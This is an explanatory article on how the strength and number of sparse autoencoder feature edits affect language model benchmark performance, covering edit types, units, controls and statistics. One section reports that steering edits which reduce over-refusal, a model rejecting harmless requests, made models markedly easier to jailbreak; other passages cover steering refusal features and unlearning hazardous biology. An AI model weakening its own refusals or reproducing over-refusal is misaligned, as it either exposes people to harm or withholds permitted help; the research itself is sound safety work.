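# How the Strength and Number of Sparse Autoencoder Feature Edits Affect Language Model Performance

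## Sparse autoencoder features and what it means to edit them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to predict the next word of a text. The SAE rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many features match something a person can name, such as a landmark, a language or a type of programming bug. Anyone with access to the running model can edit a feature by turning it up or down. An edit can shift the model's output in the intended direction, but it can also make the model worse at tasks that seem unrelated to the feature. How much worse depends on how strongly the edit changes the features and how many it changes.

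### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

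Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so every later layer can read a change made at a middle layer. The stream's individual coordinates mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the stream holds recognisable concepts, they are more likely to lie along directions that combine many coordinates, and researchers have to find those directions.

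### How an autoencoder splits the stream into features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses. One is that models represent concepts as directions. The other is that models fit in more concepts than they have dimensions, by using directions that are almost but not exactly perpendicular. An SAE is a way of recovering such directions from data. Its first half, the encoder, takes a residual stream vector x and computes an activation for each feature i:

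zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned offset. The maximum turns negative scores into zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the activations:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + e

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, which the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. The offset b is the same for every input, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the sum misses. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on the size of the activations, and the penalty drives most activations to zero. If each dᵢ has length 1, as Templeton and colleagues ensure by rescaling, then zᵢ is the distance that feature i moves the vector.

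Other SAE designs enforce sparsity differently. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering which language a model writes in, describes two common ones. The Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations, and the JumpReLU SAE sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error can therefore contain up to about a third of the variance, which is far too much to discard. The team edits only the reconstruction and adds the error back unchanged, so an edit that changes no feature has no effect on the model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with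 Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) also kept the error term. It used a much smaller SAE, with 24,576 features, of which 32 were active at a time. This SAE read the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the SAE three features, for bridges, French text and San Francisco. Let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, with offsets of −1.0, −1.5 and −1.5, and let b be zero. For the vector x = (3.0, 1.0) the SAE gives:

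| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder score | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 2.0 | (2.0, 0) |
| French text | (0, 1) | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| San Francisco | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.2, 0.9) |

The contributions add up to (3.2, 0.9), and the error is the remaining (−0.2, 0.1). Raising the San Francisco activation from 1.5 to 4.5 adds three more units of that feature's direction, or (2.4, 1.8), so the later layers receive (5.4, 2.8) instead of (3.0, 1.0). The vector's length grows from about 3.2 to about 6.1. Setting the same activation to zero would leave (1.8, 0.1).

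The edit directly changed only one activation, but running the encoder on the new vector gives 4.4 for the bridges feature instead of 2.0, and 1.3 for the French text feature, which was inactive. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so moving the vector along one also moves it partly along the others. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, and most pairs of features overlap far less than these, but there may be millions of features to overlap with.

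### Why researchers edit features

Researchers edit features partly to test whether they have any causal effect on the model's output. They name a feature after the texts on which it is active, but Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. One of the features they studied was active on errors in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero. When they held it at three times its highest observed activation while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they held it at minus five times that maximum on code with a real bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

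The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the same study, and much of the later work on SAE edits builds on it. The feature was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, meaning that they fixed its activation at a chosen value regardless of its original value, in this case at ten times its maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge. Within days, Anthropic put an edited model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge. Anthropic produced this behavior by changing the model's activations, without hidden instructions in the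 prompt or further training.

Other researchers want the changed behaviour for its own sake. O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature tied to refusal so that Phi-3 Mini would refuse more unsafe requests without retraining. Edits can also suppress a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Farrell and colleagues used SAE features to make a model unlearn biology knowledge.

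The Golden Gate demonstration gave striking examples but did not show whether the edited model could still do everything else. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this five months later on 29 features. In one of the original examples, Templeton and colleagues took a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that was active on functions that add numbers and clamped it to five times its maximum. The model then gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The answer is wrong, but it fits the feature's label, since 1 plus 2 is 3. Some of the drop in test scores after an edit can therefore come from the intended effect appearing where it isn't wanted, rather than from general damage to the model.

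### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the usual score is the percentage the model gets right. Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in research on SAE edits.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Answer format | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional knowledge in 57 subjects | One of four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Research questions answered from biomedical abstracts | Yes, no or maybe | About 33% |
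| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Multiple choice or free text, depending on the version | Depends on the version |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options | 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | A number that the model works out | Near 0% |
| AIME | A mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students | A whole number from 0 to 999 | About 0.1% |

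Anthropic tested general capability with MMLU and PubMedQA, while O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Work on reasoning uses GPQA and AIME, which are harder. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested edits to Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, an open model from Google, on the 2024 AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the hardest GPQA questions.

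The last column of the table matters because it sets how far a score can fall. Without any edit, Phi-3 Mini scored 68.8% on MMLU and 82.5% on GSM8K in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues. An edit that wiped out everything the model knew would still leave it at around 25% on MMLU, provided it went on choosing letters, so it has about 44 points to lose there. On GSM8K it can lose all 82.5. A fall of ten points is therefore a larger share of the model's real ability on the first test than on the second. (Guessing on PubMedQA has a further catch: "yes" is the most common correct answer, so a model that says yes to everything beats the one-in-three rate.)

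Answer length also differs. MMLU needs a single letter, while the AIME and GPQA runs on Gemma asked for written-out reasoning and allowed up to 16,384 new tokens per answer. Templeton and colleagues applied their edits at every token position. Such an edit affects every step of a long solution, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

### Strength as a dose

Pharmacologists describe a drug with a dose-response curve, which plots the size of its effect against the dose. The curve can have a threshold, below which there is no measurable effect, and a plateau, where a higher dose adds no further effect. The dose that produces half of the maximum effect, called the EC50, measures potency, and the height of the plateau measures efficacy. Unwanted effects have their own curve, and doctors try to stay in the range of doses where the benefit is already large and the harm is still small.

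The vocabulary applies quite well to edits. Strength is the dose, the change in behaviour is the wanted response, such as more refusals or more talk of bridges, and benchmark scores measure the harm. The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments provide a few rough points. Templeton and colleagues mostly used strengths between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation, where the output changed in recognisable ways. They found that values around 100 times the maximum in either direction typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They report no benchmark scores across this range, so the shape of the harm curve between those points has to come from other studies.

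An edit's effect at one strength can be misleading, which is a good reason to measure the whole curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether a steering vector has the same effect in ordinary chat as when the model works as an agent that uses tools. The vectors were dense directions computed from contrasting prompts, not taken from an SAE. A common summary is the ratio of the two effects at one chosen strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, that ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength. In all five combinations of model and target behaviour that Pinto could score this way, the vector looked weaker in the agent at some strengths and stronger at others. The fitted plateaus hardly differed between the two settings, but in most combinations the midpoint of the curve moved. A measurement at a single strength cannot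 separate a shift in potency (the midpoint) from a change in efficacy (the plateau). This argument does not depend on where the direction came from, so it should hold for SAE features too, though the numbers may differ.

The analogy with a drug dose has limits. A strength of 10 has no fixed meaning across models, whereas ten milligrams of a drug is the same amount in every patient. The highest strengths in Pinto's experiments ranged from 13 to 4,096. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which uses the word "dose" for edits along an SAE decoder direction, explains that the typical length of the residual stream differs by orders of magnitude between models and between depths in one model. Unlike a drug dose, an edit can have a negative strength. The intended effect can also fall at high strengths instead of leveling off. In one of Pinto's runs, on the open model OLMo-2-7B, the measured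 effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 but fell back to about zero at 43 because the model's output had become incoherent.

Two questions are central to research on how SAE edits affect performance. The first is how a model's benchmark scores change as one edit grows stronger, including whether they start to fall at once or only past some threshold, and how fast they fall from there. The second is how scores change as the number of edits grows. Two edits at the same layer add two vectors to the residual stream, but the later layers are not linear, so the losses in score need not add up in the same way. This matters in practice because several features often affect the same behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found five that influence refusal in Phi-3 Mini. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they had to push single features beyond their natural range because a feature is normally active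 together with several related ones, and they were moving only one. If that is right, several weak edits might achieve the same effect as one strong edit, with either a smaller or a larger loss in performance.

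## The ways to edit a feature and the units of strength

Every common edit to a single feature moves the residual stream vector along that feature's decoder direction. The edits differ in how far they move it and in whether that distance depends on the input. Below, h is the residual stream vector at one token position (x in the earlier equations), z is the feature's activation there, d is the feature's decoder direction, and h′ is the edited vector.

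### The operations

Additive steering adds the same multiple of the decoder direction at every token it touches:

h′ = h + αd

In additive steering, the researcher chooses the coefficient α, and the SAE doesn't have to run because the formula needs only the direction d. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used additive steering for their main SAE results in *AXBENCH*, a comparison of steering methods on two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They had no SAE for the instruction-tuned version of the smaller model, so they used one for the base model. An additive edit takes only a direction from such a mismatched SAE, while any edit that depends on the activation z also needs the encoder to give sensible activations for a slightly different model.

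Clamping at a value c takes out the feature's present contribution, zd, and puts in cd, while the other features and the reconstruction error stay as they were:

h′ = h − zd + cd = h + (c − z)d

A clamp is therefore additive steering with a coefficient, c − z, that changes from token to token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, clamping the San Francisco activation at 4.5 raised it from 1.5 and moved the vector 3 units, to (5.4, 2.8). Additive steering with α = 4.5 would have moved the vector 4.5 units, to (6.6, 3.7).

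A clamp needs the encoder to find z. In most designs, the encoder weights for that one feature are enough, but Wu and colleagues point out that a Top-K SAE needs the whole encoder to rank the feature's score against all the others. The clamp sets the activation to c only in the SAE's sum. Running the encoder again on h′ can give more or less than c, because encoder weights and decoder directions are separate learned quantities.

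A third option is to multiply the activation by a factor k:

h′ = h + (k − 1)zd

Multiplying a feature's activation does nothing where the feature is absent. O'Brien and colleagues tried it on their refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, hoping to strengthen refusal only where the model already leaned toward it. They needed very large factors. At 100, the model refused slightly more safe prompts and its benchmark scores held steady, but past 500 its MMLU score dropped sharply. Because multiplying zero gives zero, the encoder must have given the feature some small score on many ordinary MMLU questions. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied what they call the pre-activation, which in a Top-K SAE normally means the score before the ranking. If so, a large factor could also activate a feature that would otherwise have counted as absent.

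Setting the activation to zero, often called ablation, is the same edit as a clamp at zero or a multiplication by zero:

h′ = h − zd

This edit removes only what the SAE attributes to the feature. In the two-dimensional example, it removed 1.5 of the original vector's 3.0 units along the San Francisco direction. The other 1.5 units came from the bridges feature and the error term, which overlap with that direction. An edit that removed the whole component along d would be twice as large.

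Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted two small Gemma models to fail questions about hazardous biology, and found that zero was not enough. With one biology feature at zero, the older of the two models still gave the right answer to a test question with a probability above 99%. They went on to clamp features to a negative value −a, but only at tokens where the feature was active:

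h′ = h − (a + z)d where z > 0, and h′ = h elsewhere

The encoder never outputs a negative activation, so this edit takes the feature outside its natural range by design. Without the condition, the clamp would also shift every token unrelated to biology by −a.

### What each edit does at different tokens

The table shows how many units of d each edit adds at three token positions.

| Edit | Feature absent (z = 0) | Weakly active (z = 2) | Strongly active (z = 8) |
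|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | +5 | +3 | −3 |
| Clamp to 5 only if z is lower | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Multiply by 2 | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Clamp to −5 where active | 0 | −7 | −13 |

Additive steering raises the feature's activation by the same amount at every token. The activations become 5, 7 and 13, which preserves the differences between tokens for later layers. Clamping sets every activation to 5, which removes those differences and raises the activation most where the feature was absent. At the third token, where the text is most clearly about the feature's concept, clamping lowers the activation from 8 to 5, even if the researcher wanted to increase it.

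*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses additive steering to avoid these changes of sign. Wu and colleagues tested the clamp in the table's third row, which raises low activations and leaves high ones alone. It made no significant difference to how well the clamp steered, which is unsurprising because 12 of the 14 strengths they tried were above the feature's maximum activation. A clamp suppresses the feature only where the activation is already higher than the clamp value. When the clamp is above the recorded maximum, that can happen only if a token exceeds that maximum, so the two kinds of clamp were the same edit at most of their settings.

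Clamping and adding also have the same effect on most tokens. In the SAE of O'Brien and colleagues, 32 of 24,576 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on about one token in 768. On the other 767, clamping the feature to 5 and adding 5 to it do the same thing. But a steered feature is active more often than it would be in average text, because once the model starts to write about bridges, its own words activate the bridge feature. Additive steering then increases that activation further, while a clamp holds the total fixed. This may be one reason the two methods can perform differently, as they did for Wu and colleagues, whose clamped models did worse on average.

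### Leaving out the reconstruction error

The clamp formula above holds only if the edit keeps the reconstruction error e. Some implementations replace the model's vector by the SAE's edited reconstruction and drop the error. The later layers then receive:

h′ = h − e + (c − z)d

In the two-dimensional example, the result would be (5.6, 2.7) instead of (5.4, 2.8). Every position that passes through the SAE loses e, including positions where the feature does not change.

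The SAE's reconstruction error can be larger than many deliberate edits. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the error holds at most 35% of the variance. Because variance is a squared distance, an error at that limit is typically √0.35, or about 0.59, times as long as the distance between a vector and the average vector.

O'Brien and colleagues make the error term optional in their formal description of clamping. They also measured how the SAE affects Phi-3 Mini when no feature is edited.

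| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| SAE reconstruction, no edit | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

They describe performance as largely unaffected, which is fair compared with strong steering. But a change of two or three points is as large as the effect of a weak edit. For example, when they clamped two refusal features at 4, the MMLU score was 3.0 points below the original model's.

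An edited run without the error term therefore needs the unedited SAE run as its baseline. If such an edit scored 64.5% on MMLU and 82.5% on GSM8K, a comparison with the original model would appear to show that it lowered MMLU by 4.3 points and left GSM8K unchanged. Compared with the unedited SAE run, it lowered MMLU by 2.0 points and GSM8K by 3.2, so the larger loss was on GSM8K. This problem doesn't arise if the edit keeps the error term, or with additive steering, where h never passes through the SAE.

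### Four units of strength

Papers state strength in four main units. Two of them, the raw coefficient α and the clamp value c, are on the scale of the feature's activation z. The distance an edit moves the vector also depends on the length of the decoder direction, ‖d‖. Additive steering moves the vector by |α| · ‖d‖, and a clamp moves it by |c − z| · ‖d‖.

If ‖d‖ is 1, the coefficient equals the distance, but some SAEs store directions of other lengths. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary during training and applied the sparsity penalty to each activation multiplied by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the SAE could have lowered the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions, without changing the reconstruction. They report this product as the feature's activation. Someone who uses such an SAE's stored values without this correction will get a different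 strength from the same coefficient.

The third unit is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues used it for clamps, and Wu and colleagues also used it for additive steering, setting α to a steering factor times the maximum. An advantage of this unit is that it relates the edit to the feature's natural range, but the maximum depends on the text used to measure it. Farrell and colleagues ran about 176,000 tokens from each of two sources through one Gemma model and recorded the activation of a feature for evolution and natural selection. Its maximum was 10.88 on questions about hazardous biology and 2.6 on general web text, so "five times the maximum" could mean 54.4 or 13.0.

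Wu and colleagues took the maximum activations of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the features of open models. Recomputing the maxima from their own test data had little effect on steering quality. However, they also selected the best of 14 factors for each concept, so a different factor can offset a change in the maximum and produce nearly the same edit. The check therefore doesn't show that a fixed multiple of the maximum gives the same edit strength across datasets.

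The fourth unit is the distance an edit moves the residual stream vector, as a share of the vector's typical length at that layer. At a strength of 25%, the added vector is a quarter of that typical length.

### One edit in all four units

Suppose residual stream vectors have a typical length of 32, a feature's stored decoder direction has length 0.4, and the feature's maximum activation on a reference text is 5. If a researcher adds 20 times the stored direction, the residual stream vector moves by 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is 25% of its typical length. The coefficient is 20 / 5 = 4 times the feature's maximum activation.

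Suppose a second researcher rescales the direction to length 1. The activations must then be multiplied by 0.4 to keep the feature's contributions unchanged, so the maximum activation becomes 2 and the same edit has a coefficient of 8.

A third may use an SAE trained on rescaled vectors. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, scaled the model's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In this example, that would double all distances and the typical length, which would become √4,096 = 64.

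| Unit | Stored direction, length 0.4 | Direction of length 1 | Direction of length 1, vectors scaled up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Clamp value, feature absent | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Clamp value, feature at 60% of maximum | 23 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| Multiple of maximum activation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of typical length | 25% | 25% | 25% |

All three columns describe the same change to the model. The third row differs from the second because a clamp has to make up for the activation already there. Where the stored activation is 3, the clamp has to be at 23 to push a token by the full 8 units.

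The rescaling does not change an edit's strength in the last two units, but neither unit can replace the other. Suppose a second feature in the same stream had a maximum of 20 on a direction of length 1. An edit of four times its maximum would move the vector by 80, or 250% of the vector's typical length. The multiple is the same as before, but the disturbance is ten times as large. Converting between the two units requires the feature's maximum, the text it came from and the typical length of the residual stream.

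### Why a 5 in one paper is not a 5 in another

A strength of 5 means different things in different papers. For Templeton and colleagues, it means five times a feature's maximum activation. For O'Brien and colleagues, it is a clamp value on the scale of their own SAE's activations. Wu and colleagues would multiply the maximum by 5 and add the result, so a token already at the maximum would end up at six times the maximum rather than five.

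The same coefficient, defined the same way, can produce edits of different relative strength in different models. Duan used α = 1.0 in four models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The typical length of the residual stream varies widely between models, so α = 1.0 probably amounted to a very different fraction of that length in each.

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs on Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B with the same procedure and steered both models after the sixth layer. With two refusal features clamped at 4, Phi-3 Mini scored 84.5% on GSM8K, slightly above its unedited 82.5%. With a single refusal feature clamped at 4, Llama fell from 78.9% to 0.4%. We can't tell from the clamp value alone whether the edit was larger relative to the residual stream in Llama than in Phi-3 Mini, or whether an edit of the same relative size harms Llama more.

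### Which tokens receive the edit

Strength measures the size of the edit at one token position, so the total effect also depends on how many positions are edited. Researchers can edit the whole prompt and the answer, only the final token of the prompt, or only the tokens that the model generates.

An edit to the whole prompt changes how the model processes the question. Each layer contains a step called attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so an edited token can influence every token after it. O'Brien and colleagues put five solved examples before each MMLU question and eight before each GSM8K problem, so an edit at every position also alters the model's internal representation of those examples.

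Duan edited only the final token of 48-token passages and recorded how the model's next-token prediction changed. This isolates the edit's immediate effect but doesn't measure effects that accumulate when the same edit continues through a long answer.

Editing only the generated tokens does not affect how the model processes the prompt, but it can prevent a benchmark from detecting the edit. A model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt. If the edit starts one position later and the answer is a single letter, the edit cannot change the score at any strength. O'Brien and colleagues asked for the word "ANSWER" before the letter, so in their format a few edited tokens could still precede the letter. On GSM8K, the edit would still apply to nearly the whole solution.

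The conditional clamp of Farrell and colleagues edits only the positions where the text activates the chosen feature. A biology question may activate it at many tokens and a history question at none, so the same clamp value can be a heavy edit on one benchmark and no edit on another.

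## How to measure the effect on performance

To measure how much an edit harms performance, researchers apply it at a series of strengths and score the model at each one. They also need to check that the edit has the intended effect, because an edit that does nothing would also leave performance unchanged. Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet one at a time, at nine factors from −20 to 20, and measured social bias and general capability. They ran every test on every feature, including tests unrelated to the feature's label.

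### The experiment in order

An experiment begins with the choice of features. Anthropic chose them by the texts on which they were active, while O'Brien and colleagues chose them by their effect. They listed the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of one refusal by Phi-3 Mini, then clamped candidates at 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts. Choosing by effect finds features that work, but the best candidate's score on the selection prompts is likely to be a little too high because it is partly due to luck. The final measurement therefore needs new prompts.

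The next step is to choose the unit and range of strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, set the range from the average length of the residual stream at the edited layer. Their largest coefficient was 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B (63% of an average length of about 1,577), 400 in Gemma-2-2B (52% of about 772) and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B (29% of about 35). These percentages depend on which tokens go into the average. In the Qwen model, the average length was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text, so a coefficient of 1,000 was 119% of the average over the generated text.

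The grid of edit strengths should include zero and extend in both directions, since raising and lowering a feature can harm performance by different amounts. A coarse sweep shows roughly where the score begins to fall, and a second sweep can test more strengths around that point.

At each strength, the researcher tests the target behaviour and runs at least one unrelated benchmark. Plotting both results against strength lets the researcher compare two edits at equal effect rather than equal strength. Bhandari and Wade (2026) did this for dense steering vectors in *Steering Under Compression*. They found the strength at which the behaviour had moved a given fraction of the way to its maximum, such as half, and recorded how much accuracy the model had lost at that strength.

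The benchmark also has to be sensitive to the edit. Bhandari and Wade edited only the last token position at each step, so a single-letter MMLU answer received one edit, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat across all the settings they tested. When they edited all positions as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They therefore switched to GSM8K, which has longer answers.

Finally, the experiment should be repeated with different questions, and also with different features if the claim is about features in general. Rerunning the same questions with the same edit shows only how much the model's answers vary at random.

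### Controls

Four control runs help to separate the effect of the chosen feature from other causes.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| No edit | How high the score was to begin with |
| SAE reconstruction, no edit | How much the score changes because the SAE's version replaces the original vector |
| Random direction of equal length | Whether any push of that size does the same damage |
| Random feature at equal length | Whether any feature from the SAE does the same damage |

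The reconstruction run matters only for edits that drop the reconstruction error. The random-direction control is a random vector rescaled to the length of the edit. A clamp moves the activation vector by a different distance at each token, so the control must be rescaled at each token too. One random direction is not enough, because directions differ in how they affect performance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random directions at one strength and collected 2,400 answers.

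In that experiment, a random push reduced the variety of words in the output to 65% of its normal level. The control therefore shows how much damage a push of that size does in an arbitrary direction, and the feature's own contribution is any difference from that damage.

A random feature is a stricter comparison, because SAE directions come from patterns in the model's activations. Farrell and colleagues drew features at random from those active on a biology question and suppressed them one by one. Suppressing some of them did not change the answer, and suppressing others changed it but had large side effects. Only suppressing the biology features removed the answer with small side effects.

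They also ran a control that clamped an unrelated feature wherever a biology feature was active, so the edit happened at the same tokens but in a different direction. In the newer of their two Gemma models, the control removed much less biology knowledge than the real edit and harmed performance on ordinary text more. In the older model, it worked as well as the real edit, so the result there may have depended mainly on making a large edit at the right tokens, and little on the biology directions themselves.

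### What to measure

Benchmark accuracy is the easiest outcome to interpret, but it changes only when an answer changes. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 95% to 55%, the model's top choice is still right and the score stays the same. Accuracy also measures only the skills that the benchmark tests. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its study and suggests that people could directly compare edited models' answers.

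Added loss measures how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(correct next token)

and the added loss is the edited model's loss minus the original's. It can register damage that accuracy misses. When Farrell and colleagues pushed a biology feature past −20, the added loss on 50,000 tokens of web text grew by several orders of magnitude, though it remained tiny, while accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any clamp value down to −30.

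Loss and benchmark accuracy can also rank methods differently. On the newer Gemma model, Farrell and colleagues compared SAE edits with a method that retrains some of the model's weights. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE edits increased loss less but reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more. Predicting most tokens in web text requires no exam knowledge or long reasoning, so the average loss can hide damage to either.

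KL divergence compares the model's complete next-token predictions before and after the edit, without reference to a correct answer. If p is the original probability of each possible token v and q the edited one, then

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

KL divergence is zero when an edit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and it grows with any change, good or bad. Suppose the original model gives "big" and "large" 50% each, and an edit changes these to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51, even though either word is acceptable. Now suppose the original model gives the correct answer, B, 55% and C 45%, and an edit swaps those probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.02, but the model's top choice is now wrong.

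For longer outputs, many researchers ask another language model to rate their coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a five-point scale. They were testing Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of SAE feature edits. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30 in both models, and 10 to 30% of the answers with the top coherence rating were wrong.

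Automatic checks for repeated words are cheaper, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that they can miss badly degraded text.

### Damage outside the usual tests

An edit can pass all of these tests and still make a model less safe. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, studied edits meant to reduce over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. It tested five methods on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five methods used dense directions that did not come from an SAE.

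On MMLU, GSM8K and a measure of fluency, only one of the 20 combinations of model and method showed a significant loss. The models also still refused most plainly harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then added jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, to the start of 100 harmful requests. In all 20 combinations, the edited model was 5 to 30 points less safe than the original.

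To avoid this problem, one of the methods removes the part of the direction that overlaps with refusing harmful requests. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts harmless but suspicious-looking requests | 84% | 93% |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% | 54% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 45% | 47% |
| Safety score, harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safety score, harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 30% |

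Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and the activations of these disguised requests lie closer to those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model accept more requests in that region therefore also makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed. Editing an SAE feature that affects refusal could have the same effect, but they did not test this. Their result is a reason to include tests close to the target behaviour, under difficult conditions, alongside general benchmarks.

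### Retention

Benchmarks with different guessing rates need a common scale. Retention is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives an edit:

retention = (edited accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a hypothetical model scores 70% on a four-option test before an edit and 61% after it, and guessing would score 25%, its retention is (61 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 36/45, or 80%. If the same edit lowers its score on written-out mathematics from 80% to 68%, its retention there is 68/80, or 85%. The mathematics score falls by more points, but the model keeps a larger share of its ability.

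The formula follows from the simplifying assumption that the model answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. At 70% accuracy, the invented model would answer 60% of the questions reliably and get a quarter of the other 40% right by chance. At 61%, it would answer 48% reliably, and 48/60 is again 80%. Real models also have partial knowledge, so this is an approximation.

Retention is unreliable when the original score is close to chance. On a four-option test, a fall from 30% to 27.5% gives a retention of 50%, though on most test sets a difference that small could easily be noise. Retention can also be negative if the edited model stops giving valid answers and so scores below chance.

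### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that it could have contained, and another selection would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Sprejer and colleagues used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The unedited 8-billion-parameter model got about 64% right. The standard error of that score is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 171), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 57% to 71%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,300 questions.

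They tried 14 target behaviours on the same 171 questions, so each method produced 14 × 171 = 2,394 answers. Entering 2,394 in the formula would give a standard error of 1.0 point, but the answers are not independent. An abstract algebra question that is hard for the model in one run will probably be hard in the other 13. If the 171 questions happen to be easier than average, repeating them does not correct for that.

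Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With 171 such questions, the standard error would fall from 3.8 points with one answer per question to 2.4 with 14, but more answers could not bring it below 2.2.

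The remedy is to treat each question, with all its answers, as one unit. A bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the confidence interval. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had 96 answers to 8 prompts and measured a rate of 87.5%. Treating the answers as independent gave an interval of 79% to 93%, while resampling whole prompts gave 77% to 97%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

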